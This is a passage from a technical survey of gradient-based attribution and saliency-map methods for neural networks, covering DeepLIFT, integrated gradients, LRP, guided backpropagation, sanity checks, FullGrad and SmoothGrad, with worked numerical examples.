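which is DeepLIFT's m. With one hidden layer, the rest of the product consists of constant weights, so the two methods must agree.

The placement of the points matters when there are few. Pixel 1's derivative falls from 0.75 to 0.053 along the line, and its exact average is 0.362. Averaging it at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, gives 0.273. Using the midpoints of the same four intervals gives 0.362.

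For the ReLU version, both methods return (3, 1, −0.5, 0), the same as gradient times input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that this holds for every ReLU network without biases if the reference is black. Changing only the brightness switches no gates in such a network, so the gradient is constant along the path from black to the input. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from ordinary networks so that they could compute integrated gradients in a single backward pass. They report that accuracy suffered surprisingly little.

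### Disagreement in deeper networks

With more hidden layers, the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that always give the same output:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The networks f and g both output 1 at the input (3, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g.

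The difference arises along the line from the reference to the input. In g, the unit ReLU(x_1 − 1) becomes active a third of the way along, at α = 1/3, and the output unit becomes active at α = 1/2. The gradient with respect to x_1 is nonzero only where both units are active, which is half of the line, so integrated gradients multiplies 3 by 1/2.

DeepLIFT computes an average slope for each unit separately, using only the end points. The first unit's average slope is 2/3. The output unit's pre-activation and output both go from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1, even though the pre-activation dips below zero on the way. DeepLIFT therefore multiplies 3 by 2/3 × 1. In general, the average of a product of slopes differs from the product of their averages.

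Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw because they think two networks that compute the same function should have the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. This is reasonable if the map is meant to describe how the output depends on the pixels, but less clearly so if the user wants to know how a particular set of units produces that output.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy their full list of axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved uniqueness from different sets of axioms. The axioms still leave room for judgement. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs are (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value, an older rule for dividing joint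 costs or gains, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), dates from 2015. It passes the score backwards through the network, and each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to their terms in its weighted sum. A unit with output φ(z) therefore passes φ(z) × w_j h_j / z to input j, multiplied by the factor from the layers above.

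Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that this is the chain rule with φ(z)/z in place of φ′(z). They proved that LRP, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all fit one formula:

A = (x − x_ref) × W_1^T M_1 W_2^T M_2 … W_L^T M_L v

The first multiplication is pixel by pixel. Each diagonal matrix M_l takes the place of D_l, and its entries depend on the method:

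| Method | Entry of M for a unit | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | φ′(z) | 0, implicitly |
| LRP | φ(z) / z | 0, implicitly |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (φ(z) − φ(z_ref)) / (z − z_ref) | Chosen by the user |

A programmer can thus implement all three by changing the slope the library uses for the activation function. Integrated gradients keeps φ′(z) but averages the entire product along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

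For ReLU, φ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the gate. In a ReLU network, LRP is therefore identical to gradient times input, as Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown.

For a sigmoid, φ(z)/z is a poor substitute for a slope. It would be the average slope between 0 and z if φ(0) were 0, as it is for ReLU and tanh, but σ(0) is 0.5. The ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, although the sigmoid's slope is never negative or above 1/4. In the four-pixel network, the methods compare as follows:

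| Pixel | Gradient times input | LRP | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.737 | 0.362 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.246 | 0.121 |
| 3 | −0.118 | −0.622 | −0.122 |
| 4 | −0.197 | 0.269 | −0.231 |
| Sum | −0.243 | 0.628 | 0.128 |

LRP gives pixel 4 a positive attribution, although blacking out the pixel raises the score. Unit C outputs 0.5 for a black image and 0.269 for this one, so the pixel lowers the unit's output. But LRP must distribute the whole 0.269 among the unit's active inputs, and pixel 4 is the only one.

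The numbers can also become very large. Suppose a sigmoid unit has weights 1 and −1 on two pixels with values 1 and 0.99. Its pre-activation is 0.01, and LRP gives the pixels 50.25 and −49.75 times the unit's output weight. DeepLIFT, which subtracts the unit's output of 0.5 for a black reference image, gives them about 0.25 and −0.25 times that weight.

### MNIST networks with four activation functions

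Ancona and colleagues then trained MNIST networks with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 512 units and were 97.9% accurate with ReLU and 98.1% accurate with the others. The convolutional networks ranged from 98.6% with the sigmoid to 99.1% with ReLU. The choice of activation function made little difference to accuracy, but some attribution methods worked only with certain functions.

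The paper compared the methods by picking 100 random sets of n pixels in an image, changing the pixels in each set to zero, and measuring how well the change in the score correlated with the sum of the set's attributions. It repeated this for values of n from one pixel to about 80% of the image, and averaged the correlations over about a thousand images.

LRP failed with the sigmoid and softplus, which are both above zero at z = 0. It concentrated its attributions on a few pixels, as we would expect from the cancelling pair above. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar attributions, so the difference between products of averages and averages of products was small in these networks. DeepLIFT failed in a recurrent network that multiplies signals together, which its rules for weighted sums and activation functions do not cover.

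Blacking out one pixel at a time was the most accurate method for small sets, but became less accurate as the sets grew. The four-pixel sigmoid network shows why. Pixels 1 and 2 both feed unit A, and removing them together lowers the score by 0.482. Removing each one alone lowers it by 0.251 and 0.029, a total of only 0.280, because A remains partly saturated each time. Integrated gradients gives them 0.362 and 0.121. Their sum is right for the pair, but each value is too high for that pixel alone. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of these methods can be right for sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly.

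They also give an example from the convolutional sigmoid network, where integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle of a handwritten 0 but blacking out single pixels did not. A human might prefer the integrated gradients map, since the empty middle is what makes the digit a 0. When they removed pixels in order of attribution, the single-pixel ranking changed the score faster for about the first 20 pixels, and integrated gradients did better after that. The inputs ran from −1 for background to 1 for ink, so a reference of zero was a mid-grey image. With a reference equal to the background, the empty middle would have received no attribution.

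### The choice of reference

That last point applies to DeepLIFT and integrated gradients generally. Both multiply by x_j − x_ref,j, so a pixel that matches the reference gets zero however the network uses it. With a white reference, (1, 1, 1, 1), the attributions in the four-pixel sigmoid network become (0, 0, 0.109, 0.150). Pixel 1, which had the largest attribution, drops to zero. Pixels 3 and 4 change from negative to positive because they are darker than white and brighter than black.

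The choice of reference can matter a great deal in practice. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black reference for photographs of skin cancer because melanomas are dark, so the lesion would receive almost no attribution. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect on 500 ImageNet photographs with DiffID, a score for which higher is better. With the same network, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero reference, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

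Defenders reply that every attribution is a comparison, and that the comparison is better made explicit. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and consider the plain gradient limited because it describes only one point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also notes that an explicit reference can be an advantage because it makes the question clear. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function x_1 x_2 at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) when the reference is (0, 0), and (0, 1) when it is (1, 0). They consider both answers valid, because x_1 already equals 1 in the second reference and only the change in x_2 is left to explain.

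This reply is convincing when a neutral input exists. *WOMBAT* (2026) uses test networks that detect patterns in molecules, and all of them output "no pattern" for an input of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the reference has a score near zero and contains no signal. The black image meets the first condition in the four-pixel ReLU network, where it scores 0, but not in the sigmoid version, where it scores 0.5. For many photographs no input is clearly neutral, since objects can also be black.

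One remedy is to average over many references. Shrikumar and colleagues did this for DNA by shuffling the letters of each sequence. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced expected gradients, which uses a set of real images as references so that no single pixel value automatically gets zero. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several later methods that also average over references, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists others that change the path, for example by gradually removing a blur instead of brightening the image. The user still has to choose which images to average over or which path to take. Even with a suitable reference, the map may not be clean, because most of the gradients along the line may come from the part where the model's output barely changes. Researchers measured this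 effect a few years later.

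## 2018 to 2020: tests of what the maps describe

Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative backward signals, produces clear pictures, but by 2017 several researchers had noticed that the pictures hardly changed with the class being explained. Over the next few years, researchers worked out why and tested whether other maps describe the network any better.

### Guided backpropagation with random weights

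Nie and colleagues began with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. They proved that, when N is large enough, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever logit it explains. The plain gradient and DeconvNet return noise.

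The reason is visible in a single patch y of the image. At that position, the N filters give N units. Unit i has filter w_i, pre-activation w_i^T y and output weight v_i, which is also its backward signal. The two methods send these sums back to the patch:

- Gradient: the sum of v_i w_i over all units with w_i^T y > 0
- Guided backpropagation: the same sum, but only over units that also have v_i > 0

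For a patch of two pixels, (0.8, 0.6), the filter (1, 0) has a pre-activation of 0.8, and so does its mirror image across the patch's direction, (0.28, 0.96). A random filter is equally likely to be either one. Their sum is (1.28, 0.96), which is 1.6 times the patch. The components perpendicular to the patch cancel, while those along it always add up because the ReLU gate has removed every filter whose component in that direction is negative.

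Whether this sum appears in the gradient depends on the output weights. If the two units have output weights of 1 and −1, they contribute (1, 0) − (0.28, 0.96) = (0.72, −0.96) to the gradient, which is at right angles to the patch and so contains none of it. Positive and negative output weights are equally common, so the copies of the patch in the gradient tend to cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the copies with negative weights, so the remaining copies accumulate.

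If the weights have standard deviation c, one filter contributes on average

(c / √(2π)) × (c / √(2π)) × y / |y| = (c² / 2π) × y / |y|

to the guided map. The factors are the average of max(0, v_i) and the average length of the gated filters along the patch. Over N filters this signal grows in proportion to N, while the random deviations grow only with √N. For the gradient, the average of v_i is zero, so only the deviations remain.

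Adding up the overlapping patches recovers the whole image only approximately, because dividing by |y| makes dim patches as strong as bright ones. The proof assumes that all patches have the same norm.

Small filters are essential because the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each one. Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of a thousand 3 by 3 colour filters, which have 27 weights each. A fully connected unit has one weight for every value in the image. In their experiments, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognisable image of a cat, but a fully connected layer of 4,096 units produced noise. Even on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 filters.

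### Max pooling as a substitute for the gate

DeconvNet also blocks negative signals but does not apply the gates, so filters on both sides of the patch contribute equally and cancel, which leaves noise.

With max pooling, DeconvNet starts to recover the image too. It sends each signal back to the unit that had the largest output in its pooling window. ReLU outputs are never negative, so that unit usually has a positive pre-activation, and the recorded positions have much the same effect as the gates. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable picture instead of noise. This also explains why DeconvNet failed in the networks without max pooling that Springenberg and colleagues tested in 2014.

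The substitution is imperfect because pooling selects one unit in a window even if all of them output zero, and drops all but one if several are active. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's pictures.

### Class sensitivity in VGG-16

Depth makes little difference to the argument, because the backward signal that reaches the first layer of a deep random network is still approximately random with mean zero. Training matters more because many trained first-layer filters detect edges. Patches without edges activate few units and so disappear from the guided map. Later layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the image that looks like a drawing of the object.

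Nie and colleagues argue that every unit in the first fully connected layer sends back nearly the same partial copy, so the choice of class affects only its overall brightness. Their evidence is that two such units in VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, have very similar histograms of weights. This is weak support, since two units can have identical histograms and still connect to different features. Their tests of the maps themselves are more direct:

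- For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they drew the maps of two randomly chosen logits and measured the distance between them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet.
- They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, and the other two stayed almost the same.
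- They kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights. The guided map hardly changed. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made it blurry.

These results are strong evidence against the two altered rules as explanations of a class score. They are weaker evidence for the gradient, because its maps for two classes also differed greatly in a VGG-16 with random weights, where they were pure noise. The panda test has a similar weakness, because a slight change to the image can switch many ReLU gates and so change the gradient even if the predicted class stays the same.

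### Randomising a trained network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used random weights as a general test of saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps from before and after. A map that stays the same cannot depend on the weights they replaced. In the cascading version, they started at the logits and worked down towards the image, which took 17 steps in the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time.

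When the upper layers were randomised, the gradient map changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation map stayed nearly the same. The original experiments exaggerated this failure because a bug in the code kept the guided maps identical even when early layers were random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but their own experiments still showed no change in the guided maps when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16.

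In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network performs at chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but some methods gave similar maps for both.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the test result depends on whether the maps are compared with their signs or as absolute values. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image's own pattern appears in the map. If half the pixels of an image are 0 and half are 1, and they are multiplied by two independent sets of random normal numbers, the two products have a correlation of 0. Their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.47, because both are zero at the same pixels. Taking absolute values can therefore make two unrelated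 gradients look related. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that integrated gradients, which had failed the cascading test on absolute values, passes it on signed ones.

The plain gradient can trace edges even in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey-scale image, applies ReLU and adds up the outputs. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the nine filter weights, each multiplied by the gate of the unit that the pixel feeds through that weight. In an area of uniform brightness, these gates are the same, so every pixel there has the same derivative. Near an edge, some gates are open and others closed, so the derivative differs.

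This network has no bias, so its gates are also the same in bright and dark areas, and only the boundary between them stands out. With a sigmoid, the slopes would depend on the brightness, so the areas on either side of an edge would differ too. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a user may mistake an object's outline for the network's reasoning, although an edge detector, which uses no network, can produce a very similar picture.

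### How noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. The usual measure of change is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent result. ReLU gradients resemble noise in some respects, so part of their success may come from this.

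Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a stretch of calm water, the output cannot depend on it, whether the upper layers' weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore be dark there both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a network with skip connections that copy a layer's input past the layer, randomising a single layer left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones, so the maps should stay similar too.

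Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by blurring parts of an image and checking whether the parts each map highlighted affected the prediction most. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reversed the result of the randomisation test. The two tests measure different things. A map that outlines the main object can do well in the blurring test because the network usually relies on that object, even if the map would look the same for another class.

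The outcome also depends on the training task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers trained networks to label different objects in pictures that contained more than one. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' analysis, because networks trained on different tasks have different convolutional layers, and those layers control the patches that guided backpropagation returns. The experiment does not establish that the guided map distinguishes between two classes of the same network.

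### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found that many other methods ignore the later layers, and gave a mathematical reason. Several versions of LRP use the z⁺ rule, which divides the score only among the inputs that raise a unit's pre-activation. Unit i passes to input j the share

max(0, w_ij h_j) / Σ_k max(0, w_ik h_k)

of the amount it receives. These shares are never negative, so the map is a product of non-negative matrices, one for each layer, applied to the score of the chosen class.

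Multiplying non-negative matrices tends to make all their columns point in the same direction. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let two classes start with the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1). Repeated multiplication gives:

| Multiplications | Class 1 | Class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

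After three layers, the two classes already have almost the same map. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each later matrix mixes them with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the previous cone, and the cone keeps shrinking. A matrix with negative entries can produce columns outside the cone, for example by subtracting (1, 2) from (2, 1) to get (1, −1).

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices themselves approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix has the form cγ^T, so multiplying it by any vector v gives c(γ^T v), a multiple of c. The later layers and the choice of class then affect only the size and sign of the map, and rescaling the map removes the difference in size.

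Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with positive random matrices shaped like those of VGG-16, the product converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers mix positions more slowly than fully connected ones. With 1 by 1 filters, positions do not mix at all, so the columns align only within each position.

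To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues put two random vectors in place of the backward signal at a late layer, carried both towards the image and calculated their cosine similarity. They used 200 images and tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class:

| Method | Loses later layers? | Reason |
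|---|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients | No | The weight matrices keep their signs |
| LRP with the basic rule | No | Equals gradient times input in these ReLU networks |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative contributions can turn into each other |
| LRP with the z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Yes | The matrices are non-negative |
| LRP with double weight on positive shares and single weight on negative ones | Yes | The negative entries are too weak to stop convergence |
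| PatternAttribution | Yes | Observed in experiments, not proved |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Yes | They discard part of the backward signal |

For the methods that lose information from later layers, the cosine similarity generally reached at least 0.99, and maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because blocking negative signals is not multiplication by a fixed matrix, but Nie and colleagues' analysis explains that case.

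An experiment with DeepLIFT supports this explanation. The version tested tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

The convergence comes from the non-negative shares in the z⁺ rule, not from ReLU gates. The gates' entries are 0 or 1, but the gradient multiplies them by weight matrices that have both positive and negative entries. The z⁺ rule leaves out the activation derivative, and its shares would also be non-negative in a sigmoid network, so the same problem would occur there.

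Some researchers had tried to restore class sensitivity by using the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a converging rule only in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, this let the later layers change the brightness of large areas of the map, but not the details within them. It did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters can mix all of them.

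A map that avoids convergence can still be unfaithful. Sixt and colleagues cite a test that removed the pixels a map rated highest and then retrained the network. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than randomly chosen pixels. Convergence is also not always harmful in practice. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features may be enough to show the disease, and there is no competing class elsewhere in the image.

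### The flat part of the path

Integrated gradients still depends on later layers. It averages gradients along the line from the reference to the input to capture the part where the score rises, but gradients from the rest of the line also contribute. Miglani and colleagues measured how much of the result comes from each part by splitting the line at α*, the point where the score first exceeds 90% of its total rise, and calculating the attributions on either side separately.

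By completeness, the attributions from the flat part sum to only 10% of the change in score. Individual attributions can still be large, because positive and negative values cancel in the sum. If two pixels brighten at the same rate and have derivatives of 5 and −5, the score stays constant while both pixels get large attributions. This kind of flatness differs from saturation in a sigmoid unit, where the derivative is close to zero.

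Miglani and colleagues compared the lengths of the two attribution vectors on 2,500 ImageNet images. They also tested faithfulness by setting pixels to zero in steps of 10% of the image, once from the highest-rated down and once from the lowest-rated up. Each order gives a curve of the model's output, and the area between the two curves is larger if the ranking separates important from unimportant pixels.

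| Network | Average α* | Length ratio, flat to rising part | Faithfulness, full path | Faithfulness, rising part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.128 | 0.142 |

In all three networks, the flat part contributed more than the rising part. Gradients are smaller in the flat part, but in Inception-v3 it is about two and a half times as long as the rising part. The attributions from the two parts also pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.26. Moving the split to 99% of the rise reduced the ratio of the flat part's contribution to the rising part's to 1.57 for Inception-v3 and 0.76 for VGG-19, so the rising part then contributed more in VGG-19.

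Cutting off the flat part made the maps more faithful in every network and less sensitive to small changes in the image. The improvement is modest, the 90% threshold is arbitrary, and the faithfulness measure has the usual weakness of tests that erase pixels. All the experiments used an all-zero reference, and Miglani and colleagues left other references to later work.

In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) replaced the threshold with a continuous weight. They multiply the gradient at each point of the line by q′(α), the rate at which the model's score changes there, so stretches where the score is constant contribute nothing. They also take more samples where the score changes quickly. They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-101 by inserting the highest-rated pixels into a blurred image. It scored 0.592 on this test, compared with 0.498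 for integrated gradients and 0.535 for the 90% cut. In a separate comparison, the weighting alone raised the test score from 0.513 to 0.546, and adding the denser sampling raised it to 0.586.

The weighting in Walker and colleagues' method generally breaks completeness, although they state that the method keeps the axioms of integrated gradients. By the chain rule, the attributions sum to ∫₀¹ q′(α)² dα instead of the change in score. If the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first fifth of the line and then stays flat, q′ is 5 on that fifth and the sum is 25 × 0.2 = 5.

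### The limits of a map over pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no choice of path or weighting can give a pixel map every property a user might want. They considered piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks, and two requirements:

- Weak dependence: within one linear region, where the score is w^T x + b, the map depends only on w and b, and not on where in the region the image lies.
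- Completeness: the score can be calculated from the map and the image. This is broader than the completeness of integrated gradients.

The proof uses the fact that, with D pixels, the function in a region has D + 1 parameters (the D weights in w and the constant b), but the map has only D values. If the map varies continuously with the parameters, two different functions must therefore share the same map. Weak dependence makes that map the same throughout the region, so completeness would give both functions the same score for every image in it. But two affine functions that agree on a whole region are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. A similar argument covers maps that use a reference image.

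The gradient satisfies weak dependence but loses b. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but gives different answers within one region. Srinivas and Fleuret's example is a function of two inputs that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both are at most 1, and 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives:

| Input | Attributions | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
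| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

At all three points the score is three times as sensitive to x_1 as to x_2, yet the attributions rank x_1 below x_2 at the first point, level with it at the second and above it at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Integrated gradients could be defended on the grounds that the attributions describe the whole path from the reference, where x_2 matters more at first. The proof shows that one map cannot fully describe both the score's sensitivity at a point and its change along the path from the reference, but it does not settle which of these a map should describe.

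Their remedy is to give attributions to the biases as well. If the biases count as extra inputs, a ReLU network's score is

s = Σ_j x_j ∂s/∂x_j + Σ_k b_k ∂s/∂b_k

where k runs over all the biases. The derivatives with respect to the pixels, together with the bias terms, form the full gradient. Suppose unit B in the four-pixel ReLU network has a bias of −0.2. Its pre-activation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the score is 4 − 0.3 = 3.7. The pixels still account for 3.5, and the bias contributes −0.2 × −1 = 0.2.

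With other activation functions, each unit also has an implicit bias, φ(z) − φ′(z)z, which is the part of its output that the slope does not account for. In the sigmoid version of the network, unit A outputs 0.982, and 0.911 of that is implicit bias. The pixel map therefore omits almost all of the saturated unit's output, which appears in the bias term instead.

The full gradient also does not need a reference image. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns the whole score of 1 to the constant in front and nothing to x. This accounts for the score exactly, but does not show that raising x from 0 switched off the ReLU unit. Users still need to compare x = 2 with another input to find that out.

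A list of attributions for every bias is hard to read, so Srinivas and Fleuret also combine them into a single saliency map called FullGrad. The bias terms of a convolutional filter form a grid that matches positions in the image. FullGrad enlarges these grids to the size of the image, takes absolute values, rescales them and adds them to the map of gradient times input. The result has one number per pixel, so the impossibility proof also applies to it. FullGrad leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

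In tests on ImageNet with VGG-16, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad rated lowest changed the score less than blacking out those rated lowest by Grad-CAM, the gradient or integrated gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret chose the lowest-rated pixels because removing the highest-rated ones often had much the same effect as removing random ones, probably due to the artificial edges that black pixels create. FullGrad also did best when they removed the highest-rated pixels from small photographs and retrained the network. But a retrained network can use features that the original ignored, so this test is only indirect evidence of what the original relied on.

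FullGrad did poorly at turning one handwritten digit into another, a task that requires separating evidence for a class from evidence against it. Keeping the signs and skipping the rescaling improved the results on digits but worsened them on the photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose the processing that suits their application.

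## 2017 to 2025: noise in ReLU maps and the smoothing of the activation

The saliency map of a photograph from a ReLU network usually looks grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Backpropagation calculates the derivatives correctly, apart from rounding, so the grain is not a calculation error. It may come from measuring the effects of changes far too small to matter, or it may reflect something the network really responds to. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several causes, and many have tried to remove the grain by softening the ReLU gate.

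### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied ReLU networks with random weights. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and 200 units in each hidden layer. They calculated the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted from each input to the next like a random walk. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the derivative at one input was no help in predicting the derivative at its neighbour.

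Counting open gates explains why. Suppose two inputs each open half the gates in every layer, and a quarter of the gates are open for both. Each layer has N units and weights with variance 2/N. Each step back through a layer multiplies the variance of the derivative at either input by N × 1/2 × 2/N = 1. The covariance between the derivatives at the two inputs depends only on gates open for both, so each step multiplies it by N × 1/4 × 2/N = 1/2. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

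Skip connections slow this decay. Combined with batch normalisation, they make the correlation fall roughly as 1/√L, which is still 0.1 after 100 layers.

The result applies only to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. They also compared derivatives at different inputs, whereas grain is variation between the pixels of one map. The two kinds of variation may be connected in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to slightly different patches at neighbouring positions, but Balduzzi and colleagues did not examine saliency maps.

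### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found similar fluctuations in a trained image classifier. They moved gradually from an image to a copy with noise too faint for a human to see, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. These changed considerably along the way, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the map, although the network classified every image correctly. They concluded that the gradient at a single image is less meaningful than an average of the gradients at nearby images.

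Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages the gradients:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∇s(x + ε_i)

Each ε_i is normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ for every pixel. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a τ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, although the best level varied by image. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Bacha and George still used 50 copies and 10% noise to clean up their maps in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025).

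Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps for some images but failed on others, especially those with uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. The researchers acknowledged that the noise in the original maps might faithfully describe the network.

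### The average of a ReLU gate

The effect of the averaging is easy to calculate for a single ReLU unit in the first layer. Let the unit have weights w and pre-activation z on the original image. Noise in the pixels adds a weighted sum of normal variables to z. This sum is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ|w|, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. The gate is open for a noisy copy if z plus this sum is positive, so with many copies the average gate approaches

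Φ(z / (τ|w|))

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The gate is now a number between 0 and 1. It is near 0 or 1 if the image is far from the unit's boundary compared with τ, and exactly 1/2 on the boundary. The jump δ_k ∇z_k that occurs when a gate opens becomes a gradual change.

In the four-pixel network, a noise level of τ = 0.5 gives units A, B and C average gates of 0.994, 0.841 and 0.159. The map changes from (3, 1, −1, 0) to (2.983, 0.994, −0.841, −0.317). With τ = 0.2, which is 20% of a pixel range from 0 to 1, the map is (3.000, 1.000, −0.994, −0.012).

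These values are exact because the network has only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the same noise switches gates in several layers at once, so averaging the gates no longer gives the exact map.

SmoothGrad can also give a nonzero value to a pixel that has no effect on the score. Pixel 4 feeds only unit C, whose pre-activation, −2x_4, is positive only when x_4 is negative. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this never happens in a valid image. SmoothGrad still gives the pixel a value of −0.317 at τ = 0.5, entirely because x_4 is below 0 in some of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a source of additional noise in SmoothGrad's maps and proposes a sampling method that reduces them.

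### The sigmoid as a softened gate

The gate can also be softened without random noise, by replacing ReLU with the softplus function:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The parameter β controls how sharply the curve bends near zero, and the curve approaches ReLU as β grows. By the chain rule, its derivative is

(1/β) × βe^(βz) / (1 + e^(βz)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz)) = σ(βz)

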